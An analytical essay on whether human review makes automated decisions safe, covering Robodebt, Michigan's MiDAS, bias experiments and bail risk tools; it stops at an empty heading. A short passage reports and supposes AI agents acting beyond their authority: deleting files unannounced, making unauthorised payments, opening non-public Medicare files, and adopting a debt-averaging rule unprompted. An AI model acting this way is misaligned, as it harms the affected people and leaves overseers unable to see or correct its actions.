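The Royal Commission traced the scheme to decisions people made well before the first letter went out. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Commission's findings at length. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials at the Department of Human Services, which proposed the scheme, told ministers that it would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that the officials should develop it further.

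By early March the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the government would keep assessing income as before. The Commission found that Morrison knew the plan still used averaging, that he "chose not to inquire" why the legal position seemed to have reversed, and that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

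The Commission also found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when it was already apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Instead, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of his power. The scheme continued for almost three more years.

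#### Consequences up to 2026

In 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million, on top of a separate programme to cancel the debts and refund what people had paid. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had not seen. Two recipients sought to reopen the settlement and accuse senior officials of misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance requires, among other things, that an official either knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The claim named five positions, including the secretary and chief counsel of the Department of Human Services. The government settled, so no court tried the claim.

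In June 2026 Justice Beach approved that settlement, worth up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. Up to $475 million of it is for compensation, from which a litigation funder receives $35 million. About 116,000 people had registered. Most of those eligible can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses, though some must first show that they suffered a loss. People who became mentally ill after someone close to them died can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach thought the case against the officials was harder to prove for 2015 than for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known.

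The Commonwealth is paying this money, and individual officials have faced much smaller consequences. In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme referred some people for civil or criminal action, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. Officials could escape discipline by leaving government, and the Royal Commission recommended changing the law to let the public service commissioner investigate former agency heads.

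### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency also automated its fraud accusations, using a system called MiDAS that it introduced in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court accepted claimants' allegations about the system as true for the purposes of an early ruling. They said that the software spread a person's earnings over weeks in which they might not have worked, and treated a mismatch with what the person had reported as possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer had reason to check. If no answer came within ten days, according to the claimants, the system automatically made a finding of fraud.

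A claimant found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed more than 22,000 automatic findings and concluded that about 93% did not involve fraud. Some of those claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake, but fraud requires intent, and wage records and unanswered questionnaires are not good evidence of that.

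In a 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to review past cases. In a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### When a low score means that nobody comes

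Robodebt and MiDAS harmed people by demanding money from them. A score can also harm someone when it results in nobody helping them. Suppose, in another invented example, that a council has 10,000 elderly residents, of whom 300 can't cope alone, and enough staff to visit 200. A program ranks the residents by estimated need, and the staff receive the files of the top 200. Of these, 120 can't cope alone and 80 can.

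A careful employee can read all 200 files and notice some of the 80 unnecessary visits. But the employee never sees the files of the other 180 residents who need help, because they scored too low to be on the list.

A defender of the argument from acceptance could reply that the council acted on the scores when it used them to choose whom to visit. That is a reasonable use of "acted", and the argument already has to count some omissions as acts, such as Wells Fargo's failure to offer certain borrowers a loan modification. However, an employee who never receives a file has not accepted an output, unlike one who reads a low score and closes the file. When no employee receives the file, the only relevant choices are the council's decisions to use the program and to stop at 200.

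The program's mistakes account for 80 of the 180 missed residents. The budget accounts for the other 100, because even a perfect ranking would have reached only 200 of the 300 people who needed help. If the council had previously picked residents at random, the program is still a large improvement, since 200 random visits would have reached about six people who needed help.

These mistakes are also harder to discover than a false debt. A person who gets a demand for $5,850 knows that something has happened and may complain, but a resident who gets no visit may never learn that there was a list. The council would have to visit some residents despite their low scores to find out how many the program was missing.

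### Agents that carry out the steps themselves

Robodebt's program followed steps that people had specified. An AI agent, software usually built on a language model, receives a goal and works out many of the steps itself, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that agents may delete files without telling anyone, make unauthorised payments, or publish private data. In these cases the agent's output is the action itself, so nobody can accept or refuse it first unless someone has set the agent to wait for approval.

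Many agents ask for approval before some steps, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces material faster than its user can meaningfully review it, and that people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also think testing before release can't cover every problem, because developers build agents to be flexible and so can't list everything an agent might do. Their position paper relies on research into older automation and on programmers' experience supervising coding agents. It gives good reasons to expect some unreviewed harm, but doesn't estimate how often agents cause it when organisations use them to make decisions about people.

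In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If an agent opens a file containing someone's personal information, it may breach that person's privacy before any official uses the information to make a decision.

An AI agent could also make it harder to find the person who chose a bad rule. Suppose a benefits agency tells an agent to recover overpayments and gives it access to tax records and the payment system. The agent might start averaging incomes without anyone suggesting it, then write the letters and begin the deductions. In Robodebt, officials proposed averaging, so lawyers could object before the scheme began. Here, people would only have set the goal, granted the access and failed to notice what the agent was doing.

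### Which human acts count

People were involved in all of these cases. Ministers approved Robodebt, programmers wrote the averaging into software, and managers kept it running after the tribunal had rejected the method. Arguably, the government even accepted every debt in advance when it let the system send letters without a review, as someone who signs a blank cheque accepts whatever amount is filled in. If acting on an output includes designing, authorising or failing to stop the system that produces it, the second step of the argument is probably true, because it is hard to think of a harmful automated decision that involved none of these.

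But in that sense the claim is true of most technology. A badly built bridge also harms people only because someone designed it, approved it or failed to close it.

The broad meaning also doesn't fit the argument's third step, which says that the human who acts on a bad output can recognise and refuse it. The minister who approved Robodebt would never have seen the shop worker's $5,850 debt. He could have refused the scheme, and had been told of a reason to do so, but that is different from reviewing her case. If "acts" means that someone looks at the individual output and lets it stand, the third step makes sense, but the second is false, because Robodebt and MiDAS took money from people whose cases no employee had examined. The argument therefore works only if "acts" changes meaning between the second step and the third.

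Under the broad version, an organisation still can't claim that nobody is answerable because the software acted alone, since people chose to let it act and could have chosen otherwise. It is difficult to divide the blame among them when each made only part of the decision. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

These people also need different information than a reviewer does. A reviewer at Centrelink would have needed the shop worker's payslips. Someone deciding whether to stop Robodebt needed to know that lawyers doubted the method and that the tribunal kept rejecting it. The government had that information by mid-2017 without opening any recipient's file.

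## Why people accept an output

When an employee does open the file, the argument from acceptance depends on its third step, that the employee can recognise a bad output and refuse it. To do that, they first need a view of their own. A bank employee who reads an application and concludes that the applicant can afford the loan before seeing a refusal on the screen can compare the two. An employee who looks at the screen first may never form a separate opinion, and even one who has formed an opinion may not act on it.

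### Acceptance and belief

People accept an output for roughly four reasons. The output may seem right. Checking it may take more time or effort than the reviewer will spend. Following it may protect the reviewer from blame if the case goes badly. Or the reviewer may have no power to refuse it. Only the first reason requires the reviewer to believe the output, and several can apply at once.

Suppose a benefits clerk has to close 60 files a day, which leaves her eight minutes for each. The program recommends stopping a woman's payments because her reported income doesn't match her employer's figure. The clerk sees from the payslips that the employer's figure covers a different period, and she thinks the woman is honest. But overriding the program requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes, and she is already behind, so she stops the payments. She would truthfully say in a survey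 that she distrusts the program, even though a log of her decisions would correctly show that she followed it.

A judge can agree with a program's output without accepting it. Suppose he reads a defendant's file, decides to release her, and only then sees that the program recommends release. The output played no part in his decision. Now suppose a colleague sees the same recommendation and releases the defendant without reading the file. He accepted the output, even though without the program he would have read the file and released her anyway.

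The court's records would look the same for both judges. So frequent agreement between people and a program is weak evidence of acceptance, as with East Bank's refusals in the earlier example. Comparing people who see an output with similar people who don't is a better test, though it can't show which individuals accepted the output.

### Following a cue against the evidence

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer does something wrong because the program prompted it. For example, a clerk stops a flagged claim although a document in the file explains the discrepancy. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the program gave no prompt, as when a clerk pays an unflagged claim although the same bank account appears on two other claims.

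Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. But both kinds happen partly because people who check a fairly good program rarely find a mistake. If the program gets 98 files in 100 right and each check takes five minutes, a reviewer works for more than four hours, on average, to find one mistake. If it gets 999 in 1,000 right, finding one takes about 83 hours. Because nearly every check confirms the output, the reviewer comes to expect this and looks less carefully. A more accurate program can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

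The clerk who disagreed with the program also followed it despite having contrary evidence, so she fits the usual definition of automation bias, but her judgment was sound. A lower target might help, but training her to be more sceptical would not. It seems better to keep the term for people whose attention or judgment the program has affected.

### Professionals who made little use of the advice

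The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether professionals correct a biased program, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did sums for five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

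The researchers then trained programs to use personal details to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other traits. It favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. A "fair" version left out those two traits.

In the main part of the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third chose unaided, a third had the fair AI, and a third had the generic one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each trait had contributed. Participants' pay depended on how many sums a person they hired had done or how much money a borrower they picked had sent back. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

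The professionals followed both versions equally often. Gaudeul and colleagues' conference abstract gives the rate as 55% of cases. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives that figure for the strongest recommendations, where one applicant's overall grade was two steps above the other's. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the AI's recommendation 50% of the time, so the professionals made little use of even its strongest advice. They also rated the two versions as equally fair and accurate, despite the warning.

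The advice did have some effect. Participants without an AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI, Italians did worse than before. The researchers' accounts differ on how the generic AI affected the treatment of women. The 2024 paper reports that participants now discriminated against them, but the detailed results in the full report describe only a smaller bias against men. On either account, participants mostly followed their own judgment but still moved in the direction of the AI's bias.

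#### When deference is reasonable

Ignoring the advice did not help the participants. The full report compares the applicants they chose with the ones the AI recommended.

| Average result | Applicants participants chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Points repaid, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Points repaid, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Points repaid, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed, no AI | 59.1 | – |
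| Sums completed, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Sums completed, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Participants who chose without help did no better than chance. The AI's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers did not test their programs on a separate set of applicants. Still, most participants would have earned more by simply following either version's recommendations.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be more accurate than one's own judgment. That may be slightly unfair to the participants. They complained in interviews afterwards that they had received no feedback on their own or the AI's performance, so they could not have known that the AI was better.

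Deference is reasonable when a reviewer has good grounds to think that the output is more reliable than their own judgment in this type of case, and knows nothing important that the program has missed. For example, a loan officer might learn that the program correctly predicted 85 of last year's 100 loans and that she would have got 70 right. On an ordinary application she should probably follow it. If she hears that the applicant's employer closed yesterday, she has a specific reason not to, and last year's record doesn't tell her much about this case. (How often people are right when they depart from an output is a further question.)

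Accuracy also isn't the only thing that matters. Participants would have earned the most with the version that used gender and nationality. An employee who followed it to make money would have had a good reason, but that reason wouldn't satisfy a rejected applicant or, in many cases, the law.

A reviewer who defers to a program for good reasons still isn't judging independently. If a loan officer follows the program on every ordinary application, the bank is relying on the program alone for those applications, even though the officer's name is also on the decisions. So an organisation can't assume that its sensible, well-trained employees are checking the program, since they may have decided that checking is a waste of time.

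### Volunteers who followed biased advice

An American experiment had almost the opposite result. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people in the US to screen job candidates. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had first asked other people to rate the work histories, so that these four would be about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

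Each person did four rounds, the first without AI. The other three came in random order, with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Participants heard only that the researchers wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled people's choices and made them more efficient.

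Participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always took two from one race and one from the other. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst, the estimated chance that they took both white men was 49% without an AI, 90% when the AI recommended both white men, and 9% when it recommended the other two. The results for low-status jobs were only slightly less extreme. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices roughly matched its recommendations. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

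The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. These participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended the other two. Hiring experience made no clear difference, and neither did participants' scores on an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate, for example, being white with high status.

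Taking that test before the screening may have reduced bias a little. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias dropped by 13% among people who did so. However, the paper found that the order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the follow-up comparisons between specific groups was significant.

HCAMag quotes Wilson as saying, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." "Willing" may be too strong, because participants had little chance to notice the bias. A recommendation to interview two qualified white men looks biased only when compared with many others, and each participant saw just three sets, one of them neutral. A recruiter who reviews a single vacancy would have similar difficulty noticing bias, but someone who looked at a month of recommendations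 together could find the pattern in minutes.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments behind the 55% and 90% figures measured different choices under different conditions, so the figures are not two estimates of how often people follow an AI.

| | Joint Research Centre | University of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,411 HR and banking professionals | 528 US residents recruited online |
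| Choice | One of two applicants | Three of five candidates |
| Applicants | Differed in education, income and other traits | Four about equally qualified |
| Warning about bias | Yes, with the generic AI | No |
| Pay | Depended on the applicant chosen | Fixed |
| What the figure measures | Choosing the applicant with a much higher grade | Choosing more people from the race the AI favoured |
| Result | About 55% | Up to about 90% |
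| Result of choosing at random | 50% | 50% |

The gap most likely exists because the Washington participants gave up almost nothing by following the AI. They had to choose three of four candidates of similar quality. A recommendation helped them break the tie, and they could take both people the AI recommended and still add someone it had not. The European participants could choose only one person from each pair, and they often had opinions about income, age or education that conflicted with the recommendation, so following the AI meant giving up their own preference.

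The European professionals followed the AI they had been warned about as often as they followed the fair one, so the warning may have mattered less than expected. It is hard to say how much pay, time pressure and professional background each contributed to the gap, because all three differed at once.

Neither experiment is a strict test of automation bias. In the Washington experiment, following the AI in a single round did not go against the evidence, because the qualified candidates were about equal. In the European experiment, the AI was usually the better guide. A strict test would give people a wrong output and evidence that it was wrong, then count how many followed it. The Washington experiment does show that an output can determine which candidate reviewers choose when they have no strong reason to prefer one. That situation is common in hiring, and presumably in lending to people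 near a bank's threshold.

### Advice that matches a prejudice

People may also follow advice more readily when it suits them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call one version of this "selective adherence" in a 2023 article on public-sector decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues cite that article among several studies in which people's reliance on AI depended on whether it supported what they already believed. If this is common, reviewers would be least likely to object to a biased output when they share its bias.

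Ordinary agreement is easy to mistake for selective adherence. In an invented example, three bank employees each see 100 pairs of applicants, one German and one Italian per pair, and all three prefer Germans.

| How often each picks the German | No advice | Advice favours the German | Advice favours the Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna ignores the advice | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bruno gives all advice equal weight | 60 | 70 | 50 |
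| Carla mostly follows advice she likes | 60 | 75 | 58 |

All three agree with the AI more often when it favours the German. Anna agrees with it 60% of the time when it favours the German and 40% when it favours the Italian, although the advice has no effect on her. Only Carla shows selective adherence, because advice moves her by 15 choices when it matches her preference and by two when it doesn't.

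The abstract of the European experiment describes participants as prone to endorse suggestions that matched their discriminatory preferences. That description fits all three employees. In the 2024 paper, participants' own preferences mattered about equally whether they used either AI or chose unaided. If many had behaved like Carla, their preferences should have mattered more with the generic AI than without any AI. On average, then, the professionals look more like Bruno, with a fairly small response to the advice.

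In the Washington study, however, among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severely biased advice changed decisions by only 4% on average when it fitted racial stereotypes about jobs, compared with 49.3% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a stereotypical bias more easily and resist it. The result comes from an exploratory analysis of one subgroup, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

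It makes little difference to an Italian applicant whether the employee resembles Anna, Bruno or Carla. When the program marks him down for his nationality and the employee also prefers Germans, the employee sees nothing to correct. People are poor at recognising mistakes they would have made themselves, which weakens the argument's third step.

### Cover from blame in Kentucky

The experiments took place online, with little at stake for anyone. A change in Kentucky's bail law let an economist study real judges, whose mistakes could become public. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. Keith White, for example, could not pay $7,500 after an arrest in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

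Kentucky already used a points system to predict whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. Officials answered 12 questions about each person. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level. The judge decided within minutes.

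In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges require no money from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and it did not change how officials calculated the points. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared decisions before and after the law, using about 131,000 cases. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without requiring money rose by about 50%, relative to the change for high-risk defendants. This increase overstates the effect of the recommendation itself, because the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they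 had not, she found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases just below the cut-off for high risk.

She also looked at people facing minor charges who had none of the listed risk factors. Judges could see that these defendants were low risk without a points system, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

#### The cost of a visible mistake

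Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences a judge would face for a mistake. Most judges already had the risk levels, so information alone should have changed almost nothing. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A cautious judge therefore has a reason to require money bail even from people who are probably safe.

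In her model, the judge compares the expected personal loss from two choices. If the judge requires money bail, the expected loss is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by what the judge suffers from having jailed someone. If the judge is lenient, it is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame that would follow. The invented figures below show how a recommendation can reverse the decision without changing the risk of misconduct.

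| Invented case | Before the recommendation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misconduct if released without money | 10% | 10% |
| Blame if that happens | 50 | 30 |
| Expected cost of leniency | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of jail if the judge requires money | 40% | 40% |
| Cost to the judge of jailing someone | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost of requiring money | 4 | 4 |
| Cheaper choice for the judge | Require money | Require no money |

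The judge's opinion of the defendant is the same in both columns. As Albright told McKay, after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". By contrast, a judge who ignored a recommendation to be strict would be more exposed to blame if something went wrong. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

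Fear of blame could explain these results, but Albright did not observe judges' motives. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy, and others because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. Either motive would also have made judges more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants. The study gives strong evidence that a recommendation influences judges apart from the score behind it, but weaker evidence that they follow it because they fear blame.

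A similar change took place in US immigration detention. Hausman, cited by Albright, found that releases fell by half after the immigration agency stopped receiving recommendations to release people. But the agency's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

Kentucky's judges often departed from the law's recommendation, but it still changed the outcome for many defendants. Before the law, judges required no money in about 32% of cases, although around 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk. A 50% increase would bring that 32% to about 48%, so judges were still demanding money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

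Lenient recommendations probably improved some decisions, because a judge who thought a defendant was safe but feared the headlines could now act on that opinion. Whether cover from blame makes reviewers more or less faithful to their own view of a case therefore depends on which way the recommendation points and what they thought beforehand. The lawmakers who set the cut-off strongly influenced this. Albright calculated that a cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4, but the legislature chose 14.

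### Reviewers who cannot refuse

Kentucky's judges had unusually secure authority to override. Many reviewers have much less, and some see a decision only after it has been made. The Wells Fargo representatives who told Debora Granja that she would qualify may have had no power to make the bank agree.

It can be hard to tell whether a reviewer lacks the authority to override an output or has it but is heavily penalized for using it. One way is to ask what would happen if she refused to accept the output. If the system won't record an override, or a manager reverses every one, she has no real authority. If the override stands but she misses a target or has to explain herself at a meeting, she has authority but is penalized for using it. The clerk with 60 files a day is in the second position. This matters for blame because she could have saved the woman's payments by accepting some penalty,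 while a clerk whose overrides never stand could not have saved them.

European guidance addresses both problems. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls for systems that let operators override decisions. It also calls for operators to be able to act independently without fear of repercussions.

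Deference to an employer may be a greater obstacle than fear. After the European experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held small workshops with them. The professionals described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

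Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their attitude is familiar and often proper, because a bank doesn't want each employee to apply a personal lending policy. However, if the bank's policy makes an output unfair, a loyal employee will follow both the policy and the output, and extra time or a better-designed screen won't give her a reason to refuse.

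## Whether overriding the output prevents harm

Some reviewers do refuse outputs. Kentucky's judges, for example, still demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The fourth step of the argument from acceptance, that a human reviewer prevents harm, depends on such refusals being mostly corrections. But a reviewer can also refuse a correct output and so introduce a mistake that the program would not have made.

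### The break-even point

Whether review reduces mistakes depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reverses, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer also reverses. In a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong output removes one mistake and reversing a right one adds one. So review lowers the number of mistakes only if

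e × c > (1 − e) × f

In the invented example below, a program produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and the reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones.

| Invented example | No review | Reviewers reverse 4% of right outputs | Reviewers reverse 1% of right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs reversed | – | 150 | 150 |
| Right outputs reversed | – | 380 | 95 |
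| Mistakes in the end | 500 | 730 | 445 |

In this example, reviewers who reverse 4% of the right outputs raise the number of mistakes by almost half, from 500 to 730. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so even a low rate of needless reversals adds many mistakes. The reviewers correct 150 wrong outputs, so they break even if they reverse about 1.6% of the 9,500 right ones. Overriding reduces mistakes only if more than half of all overrides are correct. At a 4% reversal rate, 150 of the 530 overrides are correct, and at 1%, 150 of 245 are.

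The more accurate a program is, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on its outputs. If 1% of the outputs are wrong and reviewers correct 30% of those, they reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly override fewer than about 0.3% of the correct outputs. They would probably catch less than 30% of the errors, because people who rarely find a mistake look less carefully.

Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose all 10,000 outputs are recommendations to stop someone's benefit. A clerk who follows a wrong one leaves a person without money she is owed, and a clerk who reverses a right one costs the agency a payment it did not owe. If the first mistake does three times as much harm as the second, the program alone does 1,500 units of harm (500 × 3). Reviewers who reverse 4% of the right outputs do 1,430 (350 × 3 for the wrong outputs they follow, plus 380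 for the right ones they reverse). They make 230 more mistakes than the program but do slightly less harm.

Accounting for harm means multiplying each side of the inequality by the average harm of the mistake on that side. In this example, review reduces total harm if a wrongly stopped benefit is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a wrongly continued one. No data can settle whether it is, so people who agree on every figure in the table could still disagree about whether the clerks are a safeguard.

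### Judges who overrode a risk tool

The three numbers are hard to measure for scores because researchers can test a score only over many cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured them for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

For each defendant, the judges received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They could override the recommendation for any reason. They did so in 12% of cases where the tool recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

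The researchers wanted to know whether these judges chose better than the tool would have. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 later miss court or face a new arrest. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to only 12 such cases, the judge's choice of whom to release added four. The comparison keeps the number of releases the same because a judge who thinks more people should go free will see more misconduct, even if she agrees with the tool about who is riskiest.

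#### Outcomes that nobody sees

The 12 is the difficult figure in this example, because the judge detained some of the tool's 80 defendants and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank likewise never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of someone it did not hire.

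Leaving detained defendants out would distort the result. Suppose judges are good at spotting the few dangerous defendants with low scores, and detain them. The low-score defendants who remain free will then behave better than the whole low-score group would have, which will make the tool look more accurate than it is.

Guessing how the detained defendants would have behaved if released doesn't help much either. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranges from zero, if all of those defendants would have misbehaved, to as much as 98%, if none would have.

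Angelova and colleagues used the court's system for assigning cases to narrow this range. Judges worked rotating shifts, which made the assignment of defendants close to random, so different judges saw similar groups of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves when free. Where no judge had released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

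#### Nine judges in ten

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than a random draw, though that estimate has a large standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

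The judges may have jailed defendants who were, on average, less likely to misbehave than those they released, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% misbehaved, and the researchers estimated that 14.7% would have done so if the judges had released everybody. The second figure is an extrapolation with a standard error of about one percentage point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

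The main finding is sturdier, and hardly changed when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The 90% figure also appears in the version Angelova and colleagues later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

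Another objection is to how the study defines a mistake. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the study uses the same standard to evaluate their decisions. If a judge released a mother to keep her children out of care and the mother then missed her court date, the release counts as a bad prediction, even though it may have prevented more harm than it caused.

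#### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool, and their success seems to reflect skill, not just luck. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise).

These judges did not override the output noticeably more or less often than their colleagues, and they had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but this was the only difference that stood out among the several characteristics the researchers tested, so the finding needs to be replicated.

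The judges' reports contained details that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, the description of the charges, and signs of mental illness. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also released fewer defendants after hearing that police had arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while he was out awaiting trial. Their release rates fell by as much as about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the economics research bureau that issued the paper. The better judges showed no such drop.

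All 62 judges in this court knew things the program didn't, which is the usual argument for human review, but most of them predicted worse because of it. Extra information can help a reviewer catch wrong outputs, but it also gives them more reasons to reverse correct ones.

Bail may not be unusual in this respect. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. They also cite research by Finkelstein and others that found doctors and their close relatives less likely to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they know more. If so, some departures from a standard recommendation are good.

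### A trial in which the tool did worse

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, appears to contradict these results. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and eight or nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime, and committing a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the three scores into a recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment.

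Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of the cases and decided the rest without them.

| Share of cases | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both favour a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
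| Judge and PSA both favour cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA favours cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge favours cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% to about 75%. The judge's use of cash bail barely differed (25.2% and 25.6%), so the main effect was on which defendants had to pay. But the judge's decisions did not become significantly more accurate, and seeing the recommendation did not clearly make the judge better at deciding when to override it.

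Random assignment avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half contains 100 people, of whom 80 would behave well if released. The judge releases 60 of these 80 without the PSA and 65 with it, and so wrongly demands cash from 20 people without the PSA and 15 with it. The researchers don't know that the true number is 80, but the difference of five is the same whatever that number is.

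No defendant in the trial had his case decided by the PSA alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how the PSA alone would have compared with the judge. The range was narrow enough to show that following every recommendation would have led to many more unnecessary demands for cash bail than the judge made. For new violent crime, following every recommendation would also have led to more mistakes overall.

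#### Why the results differ

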